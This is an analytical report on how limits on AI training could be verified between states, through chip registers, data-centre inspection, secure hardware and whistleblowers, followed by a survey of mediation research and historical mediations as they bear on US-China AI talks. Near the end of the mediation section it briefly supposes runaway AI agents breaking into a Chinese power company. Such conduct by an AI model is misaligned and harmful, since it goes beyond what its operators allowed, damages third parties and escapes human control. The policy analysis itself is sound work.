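Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The negotiators left inspections out because the United States had already given up its programme in 1969 and because the equipment that grows germs for weapons also grows them for vaccines.

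The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists believed them.

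Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people with inside knowledge. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, described it after defecting to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Members later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose secrets about American companies and defences.

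The case is a strong argument against relying on a promise alone when cheating is easy to hide. It does not show that inspections would have caught the Soviets, who could have moved material or passed off a weapons plant as a vaccine factory. Inspections might still have made the programme smaller, slower or more expensive.

Some promises about AI would also be very hard to verify, such as the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether an officer would approve its next attack. Limits on training look easier to verify because training a frontier model takes a lot of unusual equipment.

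### What inspectors would have to establish

The fullest account of how such limits could work is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, in which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They assume that states would have to declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

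- The computers did the work that the state declared.
- That work followed the rules, for example because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared computers did no other large job on the side.
- There are no large clusters that the state failed to declare.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest of these checks to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Knowing everything about every declared data centre would help little if a state could hide an undeclared one.

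Baker and colleagues consider only jobs large enough to use thousands of advanced chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. Its draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover a repeat of work that was nearly two years old by December 2026.

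### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Chips are the natural thing to count because they are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory, then check random samples in person to confirm where they are and who owns them. The state would have to keep a register and let inspectors into the buildings where the chips are kept.

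Older chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to locate them with sales records, electricity use, tip-offs and surprise inspections. They reject a voluntary count because each side would assume the other was hiding some. Judging by the chips smuggled into China, the hidden stock could be large.

The draft would then forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their rated speed, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². The limit also follows Baruch's reasoning about dangerous plants. If all large unmonitored clusters are banned, inspectors who find one do not have to prove what it was doing.

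Satellites can help find big data centres by their size, construction and heat, and new power lines are another clue. A state could hide them by building underground or spreading the work over many small sites, but it would then need more builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the work. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Detecting a data centre is therefore less informative than detecting a nuclear test, and inspectors would probably have to go inside.

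### Checking the work without exposing the secrets

A developer's most valuable possessions are its model, training data and methods, and an inspector who copied them could give a rival years of work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check what a computer has done while keeping these secret.

One layer of verification would use security features built into the chips. A chip could sign an unforgeable record of each job, or block forbidden jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software. But hackers have broken many such features. Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Engineers can't repair some flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China might also distrust a security feature designed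 in California, and the United States might distrust one designed in China.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices, such as network taps, to the computers. The taps would record samples of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors could compare with the job the state declared. The state would have to leave that data unencrypted or share the key. The most thorough taps would also require new hardware around the chips.

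Another layer would use sensors to measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. If a data centre used far more electricity than its declared work required, it might be doing undeclared work. Sensors can't confirm that the work matches the declaration, so inspectors would also repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on computers they trust. If an operator had faked 1% of the pieces of a training run and inspectors repeated 300 of them, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. Recognising the fake would be harder, because a clever operator might design fakes that pass the test.

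The trusted computers could sit in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the machines and make sure nobody tampered with them. The inspected state would control the building, watch the staff and block radio signals. It could load its model and data, and only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail, would come out. Each side would have to trust its own guards but not the other side's computers.

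None of the technical layers is ready. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could get around them until engineers solve several open problems and skilled attackers test the results. They found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the leading designs. The technical layers may work eventually, but an agreement signed in 2027 could not rely on them.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

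The remaining three layers rely on people, and states could use them almost immediately. In a whistleblower programme, inspectors would regularly meet employees in private, so that an employer could not tell who had reported a violation. Rewards and protection would encourage reporting. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. National intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted messages and hacking, as they already do.

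Large AI projects involve many people whom these methods could reach. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254. But a large workforce doesn't guarantee early detection, as tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet germ programme for many years before a senior defector revealed its scale. AI also now writes most of the code at leading companies, so a secret project may need fewer people than before. Data centres would still need builders and technicians, who might not know what the computers were doing.

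The methods ask for very different things from the inspected state:

| Method | What the inspected state must allow | Main weakness | What a neutral inspectorate could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | A register of owners and visits to samples of chips | Chips sold before tracking began | Keep the register and make the visits |
| Security features in chips | Approved chips, with designs open to examination | Flaws that may require new chips | Examine designs and hold approval keys |
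| Network taps | Devices in data centres and readable data | New hardware for full coverage | Build, seal and check the devices |
| Sensors and repeated work | Sensors, and models and data placed in a guarded room | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error | Run the trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Private contact with employees | Loyal or frightened staff | Receive reports and protect names |
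| Interviews | Access to employees | Rehearsed lies | Ask the questions |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings | Follow up tips with a visit |

### What a neutral inspectorate could and could not do

Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party more than a rival's officials, because it has less reason to steal models or sabotage equipment. But a third party might take longer to set up and would have no spies. The IAEA, for example, has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

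A neutral body could be most useful for routine work. It could keep the chip register, seal cameras in data centres and run the guarded computers. It could also judge disputed evidence, as the scientists in the 1962 memorandum would have done. Either job would require the rules that Dean found missing on who appoints the experts, how they vote and who pays them.

Inspectors could not force their way into an American or Chinese data centre. But Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The other side would then know that something was wrong, even if it did not know what, and could stop observing the agreed limit. To prevent routine refusals, the treaty would need to specify when a state must admit inspectors.

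Scher and colleagues' draft puts the United States and China, rather than neutral states, in charge of an executive council that other countries could join later. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. The council would have to approve surprise inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. Each country therefore appears able to block an inspection of itself, which is close to what Tsarapkin wanted in 1962.

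Scher and colleagues say that the arrangement reflects where power lies, and they also let each country gather its own intelligence. That is realistic about who would have to enforce the treaty, but the arrangement would leave inspectors weakest when Washington or Beijing had something to hide. A better rule might let the technical body order a limited number of visits a year without the council's approval. The two governments would then have to agree on a number. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on one for the test ban, but their 1987 missile treaty set a yearly quota of inspections.

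Under the draft, the director of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, clusters or research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency power is useful because it would let experts respond to a sudden advance without first persuading two governments.

### Falling training costs

A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. To protect equally well, the limit of 16 H100s on an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues call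 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Anthropic's figures suggest that this problem already exists. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in AI models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That was the reporting threshold in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked, and a treaty with the same threshold would have missed those models.

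Kaplan also said that public estimates of the computing power used for these models have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge even a well-known American company's models, a treaty cannot rely on outside estimates. Inspectors would have to see the training records or measure the computing themselves.

Small errors in the chip count would also matter more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. Running at half speed, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. A secret project would need more computation than that for experiments and failed runs, but not a giant data centre.

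The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If inspectors always missed the same share of new chips, the chips missed each year would have 2.5 times the computing power of those missed the year before, and each operation would achieve three times as much. The same percentage error would therefore be 7.5 times as serious after one year.

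A model's capability also depends on more than its training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that distillation, artificial training data and later training for reasoning can bring large gains that existing rules often fail to count. A finished model can also do more when given longer to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that no model could complete a particular simulated cyberattack until testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, or pieces of text. A treaty that limited only training would miss this kind of progress.

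Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, including work on better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list. This would slow the fall in training costs, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors monitoring data centres could not detect a new idea until someone tested it there.

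The best reason to think that chips will remain worth monitoring is that AI researchers need them to run experiments, which is why Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Baker and colleagues do not expect limits like this to last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences, before the same abilities spread to everyone else.

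### Rented computing

A company can use chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors who visited only those companies would miss most of the chips. They would also have to deal with the cloud companies that rent out computing power and the countries where the data centres are located.

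Some checks are easier when a developer rents chips from a cloud company. The company already records who its customers are and how many chips they use, and it has no stake in a customer's secret project. A treaty could require it to report large jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest that failing to report a violation could be a sign that the company was involved. But a customer can use a front company, or divide a job among several cloud companies so that each sees only part of the work.

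Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection, or work on the same job. The last condition is the hardest to check because inspectors would need to combine records from companies in different countries.

Middle powers matter here even if they have no frontier developer. Inspectors would need Malaysia's permission, for instance, to check chips that a Chinese company rents there. If the countries with large data centres kept a common register of chips, they could block one way of evading an agreement. They could start before Washington and Beijing signed anything, although the register would then lack the two largest stocks of chips.

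### Openly released models

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because inspectors cannot recall a file that people have copied worldwide. An agreement that began in December 2026 might limit future training, but it would leave the open-weight models already released in circulation, including the best ones, which are only about three months behind the closed models.

People could also keep improving existing models. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans further training of these models above 10²³ operations, but runs below 10²² need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips in an office could perform 10²² operations in two weeks. Baker and colleagues accept that all but two of their verification layers may miss jobs this small. Those two inspect the chips' data directly, and both depend on technology that states do not yet have.

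The problem would become much worse if a released model could already cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that governments would then have to control both the training and running of models, which would mean more intrusive inspections. This is their main reason for wanting limits before such a model exists.

A ban on new open releases would be much easier to check. A company cannot publish a model secretly, so other states could detect a violation from outside, as they could an atmospheric nuclear test. They might not know who was responsible, because a government could blame thieves for a leak. They would also find out only after the model was public, too late for a penalty to undo the release, though it might discourage the next one.

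## What research says about mediators without enforcement power

Political scientists and economists have studied whether a third party with no power over two rivals can help them reach an agreement. Most of this research is about wars and military crises, so its lessons for AI are indirect.

### Why rivals miss deals that would suit both

War is wasteful, so there is usually some deal both sides would prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders miss such deals and found two main reasons.

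One obstacle to agreement is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each has a reason to exaggerate both. Since neither can rely on what the other says, one of them may demand too much.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but expects this to fall to 30% as its rival grows. War now would bring it 50 points, but if it waits, it might have to settle for 20. The rival can promise not to take advantage of its new strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

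Fearon considered indivisible stakes, such as a holy site, a less convincing reason for war, because states can trade other things or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because the state that loses the draw might fight anyway. This matters for AI because people who expect one side to gain a decisive lead think the winner will not share it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument about the causes of war to AI. It claims that private information and especially the inability to commit add to the risk of a pre-emptive war. If so, a mediator who only carries information would be addressing the smaller problem.

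### What a mediator can do without leverage

Mediation scholars Saadia Touval and William Zartman distinguished three roles in which a mediator carries messages, proposes terms, or changes the parties' incentives with rewards and threats. The same person can play all three, but only the first two are possible without leverage. They wrote that "leverage is the ticket to mediation" and had a low opinion of mediators who lacked it.

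Beardsley (2013) is less dismissive, and argues in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that mediators without leverage can do well when a conflict is "ripe", meaning that both sides are already looking for a way out. Such mediators can do little to make a conflict ripe. For example, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no leverage in the talks over Aceh in Indonesia, but a tsunami and the government's military gains had already given both sides reasons to settle.

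Leverage can also make a deal less durable, because parties that sign because of a mediator's rewards or threats may abandon it when the mediator loses interest. A deal made without leverage has to suit the parties from the start, so it is harder to reach but will probably last longer.

### Why rivals may not believe a mediator who only wants peace

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can be a handicap for a mediator carrying information between rivals.

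Suppose state A holds 60 points of a disputed 100 and state B holds 40. If they fought, A would expect to end up with 40 points and suffer damage worth 30. B would expect to end up with 60 and suffer damage worth between 0 and 40, with every amount in that range equally likely. Only B knows how much damage it would suffer. If the amount is below 20, B would rather fight than keep what it has.

A can offer B more to make war less likely, but doesn't want to give away more than it has to. A mediator has evidence about whether B is ready to fight, and the evidence is right 60% of the time. With these figures, Kydd's equations imply that A should offer B 50 points if it believes B is probably unwilling to fight, and about 58 if it believes B is probably ready. The risk of war then depends on the mediator's evidence and on what the mediator tells A:

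| The mediator's evidence | Risk of war if A hears "unwilling" | Risk of war if A hears "ready" |
|---|---|---|
| B is probably unwilling to fight | 20% | 3% |
| B is probably ready to fight | 30% | 5% |

Telling A that B is ready to fight makes war less likely, whatever the evidence about B shows. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always tell A that B is ready to fight. Because A knows this, it ignores the mediator, offers 55 based on its own judgement, and runs a 12.5% risk of war.

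A mediator who also wants A to do well has a reason to tell A when B is bluffing. If the mediator would also lose 30 points in a war, A can believe the mediator only if the mediator values each point A keeps at roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, which is about as much as A values it. A mediator who cared more than that about A's share would tell A to stand firm when it should give way.

Kydd says that credible mediators can reduce the likelihood of conflict, but with these figures the average risk is 12.5% with or without a mediator. The evidence points each way half the time, and the risk with a mediator is 20% in one half of cases and 5% in the other. A gains a little by making better offers. With other figures, the average risk can fall or rise.

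Kydd's two historical examples are also only a partial test. In 1982 the American mediator Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, told Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, and they did not believe him. In 1999 Serbia gave way in Kosovo after a Russian envoy sympathetic to Serbia warned of a NATO invasion. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases show that being on the listener's side helps, but not how a neutral mediator would have fared.

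Kydd's argument still implies that a UN envoy could struggle to be believed. If the envoy told Washington that Beijing would abandon talks unless it could buy more chips, American officials might reasonably suspect that the envoy would say this whether or not it was true, to save the talks. Washington might find Britain or Japan more convincing, and Beijing might find one of its own partners more convincing. But a close partner of one rival often knows little about the other, which is why Kydd thinks good mediators are rare.

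Building trust requires a somewhat different kind of mediator. In an assurance game, each side needs to know whether the other will also hold back. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that in a single round of talks neither a biased mediator nor one who only wants cooperation can help. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not expect conflict to hurt it too much. A country that would suffer if either power cheated and pulled ahead might qualify, but one that wanted a pause above all else would not, because it would vouch for either power whether or not that power could be trusted.

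Concern for their reputation can keep mediators honest. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that democracies lose more by deceiving the parties, because their media are more likely to expose it. This would make a country like Norway more believable even if it favoured neither side. The argument seems strongest for mediators who expect to keep mediating for years.

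### When a go-between adds something to direct talks

Kydd's mediator has evidence about B from the start. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) study a mediator who knows only what the two sides choose to reveal.

Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning a war over 100 points, and the war would cost it 10. War would cost B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. B will accept a demand for 50 whatever its costs, but a demand for 90 only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 brings A an average of ½ × 90 + ½ × (40 − 10) = 60 points, more than the 50 it could get for certain, so A demands 90 and accepts a 50% risk of war.

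A go-between asks B about its costs. If B admits they are high and A hears of it, A will demand 90 and leave B with 10. If B claims they are low, A will demand only 50, so B lies. If the go-between would never pass the truth on, B has no reason to lie, but A learns nothing.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when each side's secret is its own cost of war, and either side can walk away, a mediator without independent information cannot bring about any outcome that direct talks could not. The mediator's motives and the number of meetings make no difference. The parties can even choose between proposals at random without a mediator. Each names a random number between 0 and 1, and they make the choice using the part of the sum after the decimal point, which neither can rig.

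The result does not rule out help from mediators who have their own information. In 1990 Robert Gates, an American envoy, used intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war. Go-betweens can also help when rivals have no embassies in each other's capitals, or when meeting openly would hurt leaders politically. The United States and China already talk directly, so for now a go-between would add little.

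### When advice can work as well as a ruling

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) presents a model in which a mediator who can only recommend terms prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose them.

Suppose two states dispute 100 points and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. If they fought, evenly matched states would get 40 each, while a strong state would get 64 and a weak opponent 16. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength expects ½ × 64 + ½ × 40 = 52 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split of 50 each. But weak states will pretend to be strong if strong states get more.

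With these figures, the best arbitrator would ask each state privately whether it was strong. Two weak states would get 50 each. A strong state would get about 60 against a weak one. If both said they were strong, the arbitrator would let them fight 57% of the time, which would discourage weak states from claiming to be strong. Both states are strong in a quarter of cases, so the overall risk of war is about 14%.

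A mediator cannot impose the 60–40 split, and a strong state that knew its rival was weak would reject it because it would expect 64 from fighting. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator therefore recommends 64–36 about 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. A strong state that is offered an equal split cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. Given the odds of each, it expects exactly 50 from fighting, so it gains nothing by refusing. Against a weak rival, a strong state still gets 60 points on average, as it would under arbitration, and the risk of war is again 14%.

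Direct talks cannot keep a strong state uncertain about its rival's strength. A strong state will insist on 64 whenever its rival admits to being weak. This gives weak states more reason to lie, so talks have to break down more often to keep them honest. In the best honest version of the simple direct talks that Hörner and colleagues consider, the risk of war is about 21%.

In a game-theoretic model by Hörner and colleagues, a mediator must keep secrets and be willing to quit to do better than direct talks. When both states are strong, they would prefer an equal split to war, yet the mediator has to walk away without proposing one more than half the time. Kydd had already objected to models of this kind in 2003, because a real mediator who wants to prevent conflict would not walk away in that situation. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the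 mediator cannot commit to quitting. In laboratory trials of the same game, people were more honest with a mediator than with each other but did not reach peace more often.

### What separates the three results

| | Kydd | Fey and Ramsay | Hörner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state hides | Its cost of war | Its cost of war | Its strength |
| Where the mediator's information comes from | Independent evidence | The two sides | The two sides |
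| When the mediator helps | When it favours the side it is advising | Never more than direct talks would | When it keeps secrets and can quit |

The second and third columns differ mainly because of what the states are hiding. A rival's cost of war affects what the rival will accept, but not what you would get by fighting it. A rival's strength affects both, so a mediator can keep you from fighting by leaving you unsure how strong the rival is.

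The United States and China both hide how much they fear losing control of AI and what their unreleased models can do. The fear is like a private cost, and each government would tell a mediator whatever suited it. The models' abilities are more like strength. Each side might report them in confidence to a neutral body, which could then recommend terms without revealing who was ahead.

Such a body could also test the models. All three papers assume that nobody can check what a state says about itself, but testers with access can check many claims about a model. A mediator with its own laboratory would have the independent information that Fey and Ramsay's mediator lacks.

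### What the statistics show

Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues compared the three roles in crises from the same period in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006). Mediators who used leverage did most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while those who only eased communication did most to reduce tension in the long term.

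Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, found a similar trade-off over time. Mediation helps the parties settle at first, but the agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached alone, because the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) report that the risk of renewed conflict was lower for the first few years in Beardsley's study, while an earlier study by Suzanne Werner found that mediation had no effect on how long peace lasted.

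Fey and Ramsay tested their own theory on 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984, comparing different phases of the same dispute. The odds that a dispute would end were nearly three times as high with good offices, which is encouraging for countries that can offer little more than a venue. The odds were roughly twice as high with arbitration and conciliation, where the third party gets negotiations started. With go-betweens they were about one and a half times as high, but the margin of error ranges from a 40% fall to more than a tripling. Fey and Ramsay take this as support for their theory, but the data are too limited to distinguish a useless go-between from a very useful one.

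Burcu Savun found that mediators with a lot of independent information had a 40% predicted chance of success, against 1% for those with none. Savun measured a mediator's information by its embassies, trade and alliances with the parties. A country with all of these also has leverage, so the figures probably overstate the effect of information alone.

An experiment can separate the two more cleanly. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) had 212 students at the University of Maryland play out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru on computers. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and listen, and some had one who could also reward and punish them. Both kinds of mediator made agreement more likely, so the mediators without leverage did better than Fey and Ramsay's theory would suggest. But Fey and Ramsay report that only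 mediators with leverage shortened the crisis and left the players better off. Students are a poor stand-in for governments, but the researchers did decide who got a mediator.

Two other findings bear on the United States and China. Mediation has had little apparent effect on whether long-running rivals later went to war, though successful attempts sometimes delayed the next dispute a little. Among mediated civil conflicts between 1946 and 2017, those in which a mediator's leadership changed lasted up to twice as long as the others. The UN will have a new or temporary leader within a month.

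### Which disputes get a mediator

Raw success rates are misleading because mediated disputes are not a random sample. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes, 80% of which would settle without help, and 100 hard ones, 20% of which would. A mediator raises the settlement rate by 10 percentage points for either kind. If mediators take 80 of the hard disputes and 20 of the easy ones, they settle 42% of their cases, while 68% of the rest settle, so mediation looks harmful even though it helped with both kinds. If they take 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, they settle 78%, against 32% for the rest, and mediation looks far more effective than it is.

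Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, found that the selection of cases can make mediators look either better or worse than they are. States tend to accept mediation when their differences are manageable enough for it to succeed, as Egypt and Israel did at Camp David in 1978, but they may also accept it for devious reasons, such as playing for time. The usual defense of mediators with poor records, that they get the hardest cases, therefore covers only part of the bias. After allowing for selection, Beardsley found that mediation helps, and that it works best when mediators with plenty of resources use all of them.

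That finding is not encouraging for a mediator with few resources. Bercovitch and Gartner (2006), in *Is There Method in the Madness of Mediation?*, similarly found that a standard analysis of who mediates and how did not give the results researchers widely expected. If Washington and Beijing accepted a mediator on AI, they would probably be close to a deal already, and the mediator would get too much of the credit.

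### What carries over to AI

Few of the cases behind these statistics resemble the contest between the United States and China. Mediators with leverage have often been great powers themselves, usually dealing with weaker states. No third party could reward or punish Washington and Beijing on that scale, so the results for mediators with leverage mostly don't apply here.

The AI race also differs from a war, which gets more painful as it goes on and often becomes ripe for negotiation because of that pain. The race has so far brought both countries money and better technology, and most of the danger lies in the future. A mediator can describe that danger but cannot make either government feel it. A serious accident might make them feel it, unless they blamed each other for the accident.

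The speed of AI development makes mediation even harder. Evidence about which country is ahead may be out of date within months, so a mediator would need continuing access. States can also benefit from delay. Danneman (2013), in *Committing to Bargain*, points out that states can use negotiations to build up their strength with no intention of making a deal, and that a third party able to punish them can discourage this. A neutral mediator without that power could not stop a government from talking while its companies trained the next model. It could set a deadline and leave when it passed, which would embarrass the stalling side but not slow its AI development.

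The commitment problem would remain even if both governments knew exactly how strong each other's models were, because the one that expected to fall behind would still have reason to doubt that its rival would keep a promise later. Continuing inspections could reduce that doubt, but a mediator's skill at carrying messages would not.

A neutral party should therefore help most when both governments already want a limited deal but can't settle a factual question because neither will let the other examine its evidence. If runaway AI agents from OpenAI broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a neutral team could read OpenAI's logs in confidence and tell Beijing only whether the break-in was an accident.

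Kydd's problem would come up even then. Investigators who wanted above all to prevent a war would call every attack an accident, and both governments would know it. The team would need a reason to report a real attack honestly, such as a reputation it expected to need again.

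## Mediations that failed, and two that succeeded

Six well-known cases give more detail than averages over hundreds of disputes about how a mediation fails, including who refused what and when. In four of them, the mediator made no progress or the deal collapsed. In the other two, rivals close to war avoided it.

### Comparisons between AI talks and the past

Writers on AI have mostly drawn comparisons with failed treaties, not failed mediations. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites two: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Japan left the naval system openly, so its rivals knew the limits no longer held, whereas the Soviet Union breached the biological convention in secret. R Street advises Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. Its argument concerns what the parties can verify, and it applies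 equally with or without a mediator.

In *Can India bell the AI cat?*, the Indian professors Gopal and Manjunath compare AI with a mediation they regard as a success. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, leaders of the new Non-Aligned Movement met in Belgrade and sent emissaries to Washington and Moscow. The next year in Geneva, eight non-aligned states proposed a compromise on nuclear tests, which Gopal and Manjunath credit with leading to the test ban of 1963. These states had no nuclear weapons, but they had legitimacy and numbers and could offer both superpowers a way to agree without losing face.

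The mediators were less successful in practice. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on the day the Belgrade conference opened, and the United States resumed its own within days of receiving the conference's emissaries. The 1963 treaty left out the inspections and scientific commission that the eight states had suggested.

Gopal and Manjunath want Britain, Japan and India to play this part for AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that his country wanted to be an "honest broker" between the United States and China, and would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Britain also has expertise. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it.

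That gives Britain the independent information that most mediators lack, but mainly about American models. Britain is also a close American ally, so by Kydd's reasoning Beijing would find British assurances less convincing.

Gopal and Manjunath would also exempt any country from punitive controls on chip exports if it signs and accepts inspections. This exemption might tempt China more than anything else in their plan, but a British or Indian broker could only propose it, because the United States imposes the most important controls. They concede that the present White House may not listen.

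### Edward House and the First World War

Edward House, Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser, held no office. Wilson twice sent him to Europe as a private envoy while the United States was still neutral.

On the first trip, in early 1915, House visited London, Paris and Berlin to find out whether anyone would discuss terms. He suggested that Germany leave Belgium and that Britain, in return, accept "freedom of the seas", which would have loosened its blockade. Germany would not give up Belgium without compensation, and the Allies expected to drive the Germans out. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing 128 Americans, and House went home without an agreement.

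The second trip produced a real proposal, a memorandum that House and Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, agreed on in February 1916. Under it, Wilson would call a peace conference when Britain and France judged the moment right, and if Germany refused to attend, the United States would probably enter the war against it. House thought the terms should include restoring Belgium, returning Alsace-Lorraine to France and compensating Germany outside Europe. Wilson approved the text in March but added another "probably".

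Britain's war committee discussed the offer that month and decided against using it, and the Allies never asked Wilson to call the conference. Britain was preparing a summer offensive on the Somme. France was fighting at Verdun, and its leaders feared that talk of peace would hurt morale.

House blamed the Allied governments for not taking the chance. David Lloyd George, who became prime minister that December, blamed Wilson's extra "probably", which he thought had made the promise meaningless. The historian Arthur Link put more of the blame on House, for letting the Allies think he was offering American entry into the war while telling Wilson he was working for peace. British codebreakers were also reading House's telegrams home, so he could not keep secrets from the British.

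The historian Philip Zelikow thinks a better chance came later that year. According to The Washington Times (2021), he found that Germany's chancellor, with the Kaiser's approval, spent five months secretly urging Wilson to call a peace conference, and that Germany would have agreed in advance to withdraw from Belgium. On this account, Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the war, only after this approach failed.

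If Zelikow is right, the mediator missed a deal that one side was asking for. But the chancellor might not have been able to deliver it. His generals were gaining power, and the terms Germany sent Wilson in January 1917 still demanded special guarantees in Belgium.

House's case suggests that mediators can fail even when they have leverage. The United States could threaten Germany with war, and by late 1916 it could also have threatened Britain, which depended on American loans and supplies. House used only the threat against Germany, and he made it privately to the Allies, so it could not influence Germany.

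### The Lytton Commission on Manchuria

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's Council needed unanimity for a binding decision, and Japan had a seat on it. In October the other members voted to set a date for Japanese troops to withdraw, but Japan voted against it, so the decision was not binding.

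In November Japan itself proposed a commission of inquiry, which the Council set up in December. Its five members came from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, and Lord Lytton of Britain chaired it. They could study the dispute on the spot and report to the Council, but could not open negotiations or interfere with either army. Their mandate was therefore weaker than an ordinary mediator's, though the Council hoped their proposals would lead to a settlement.

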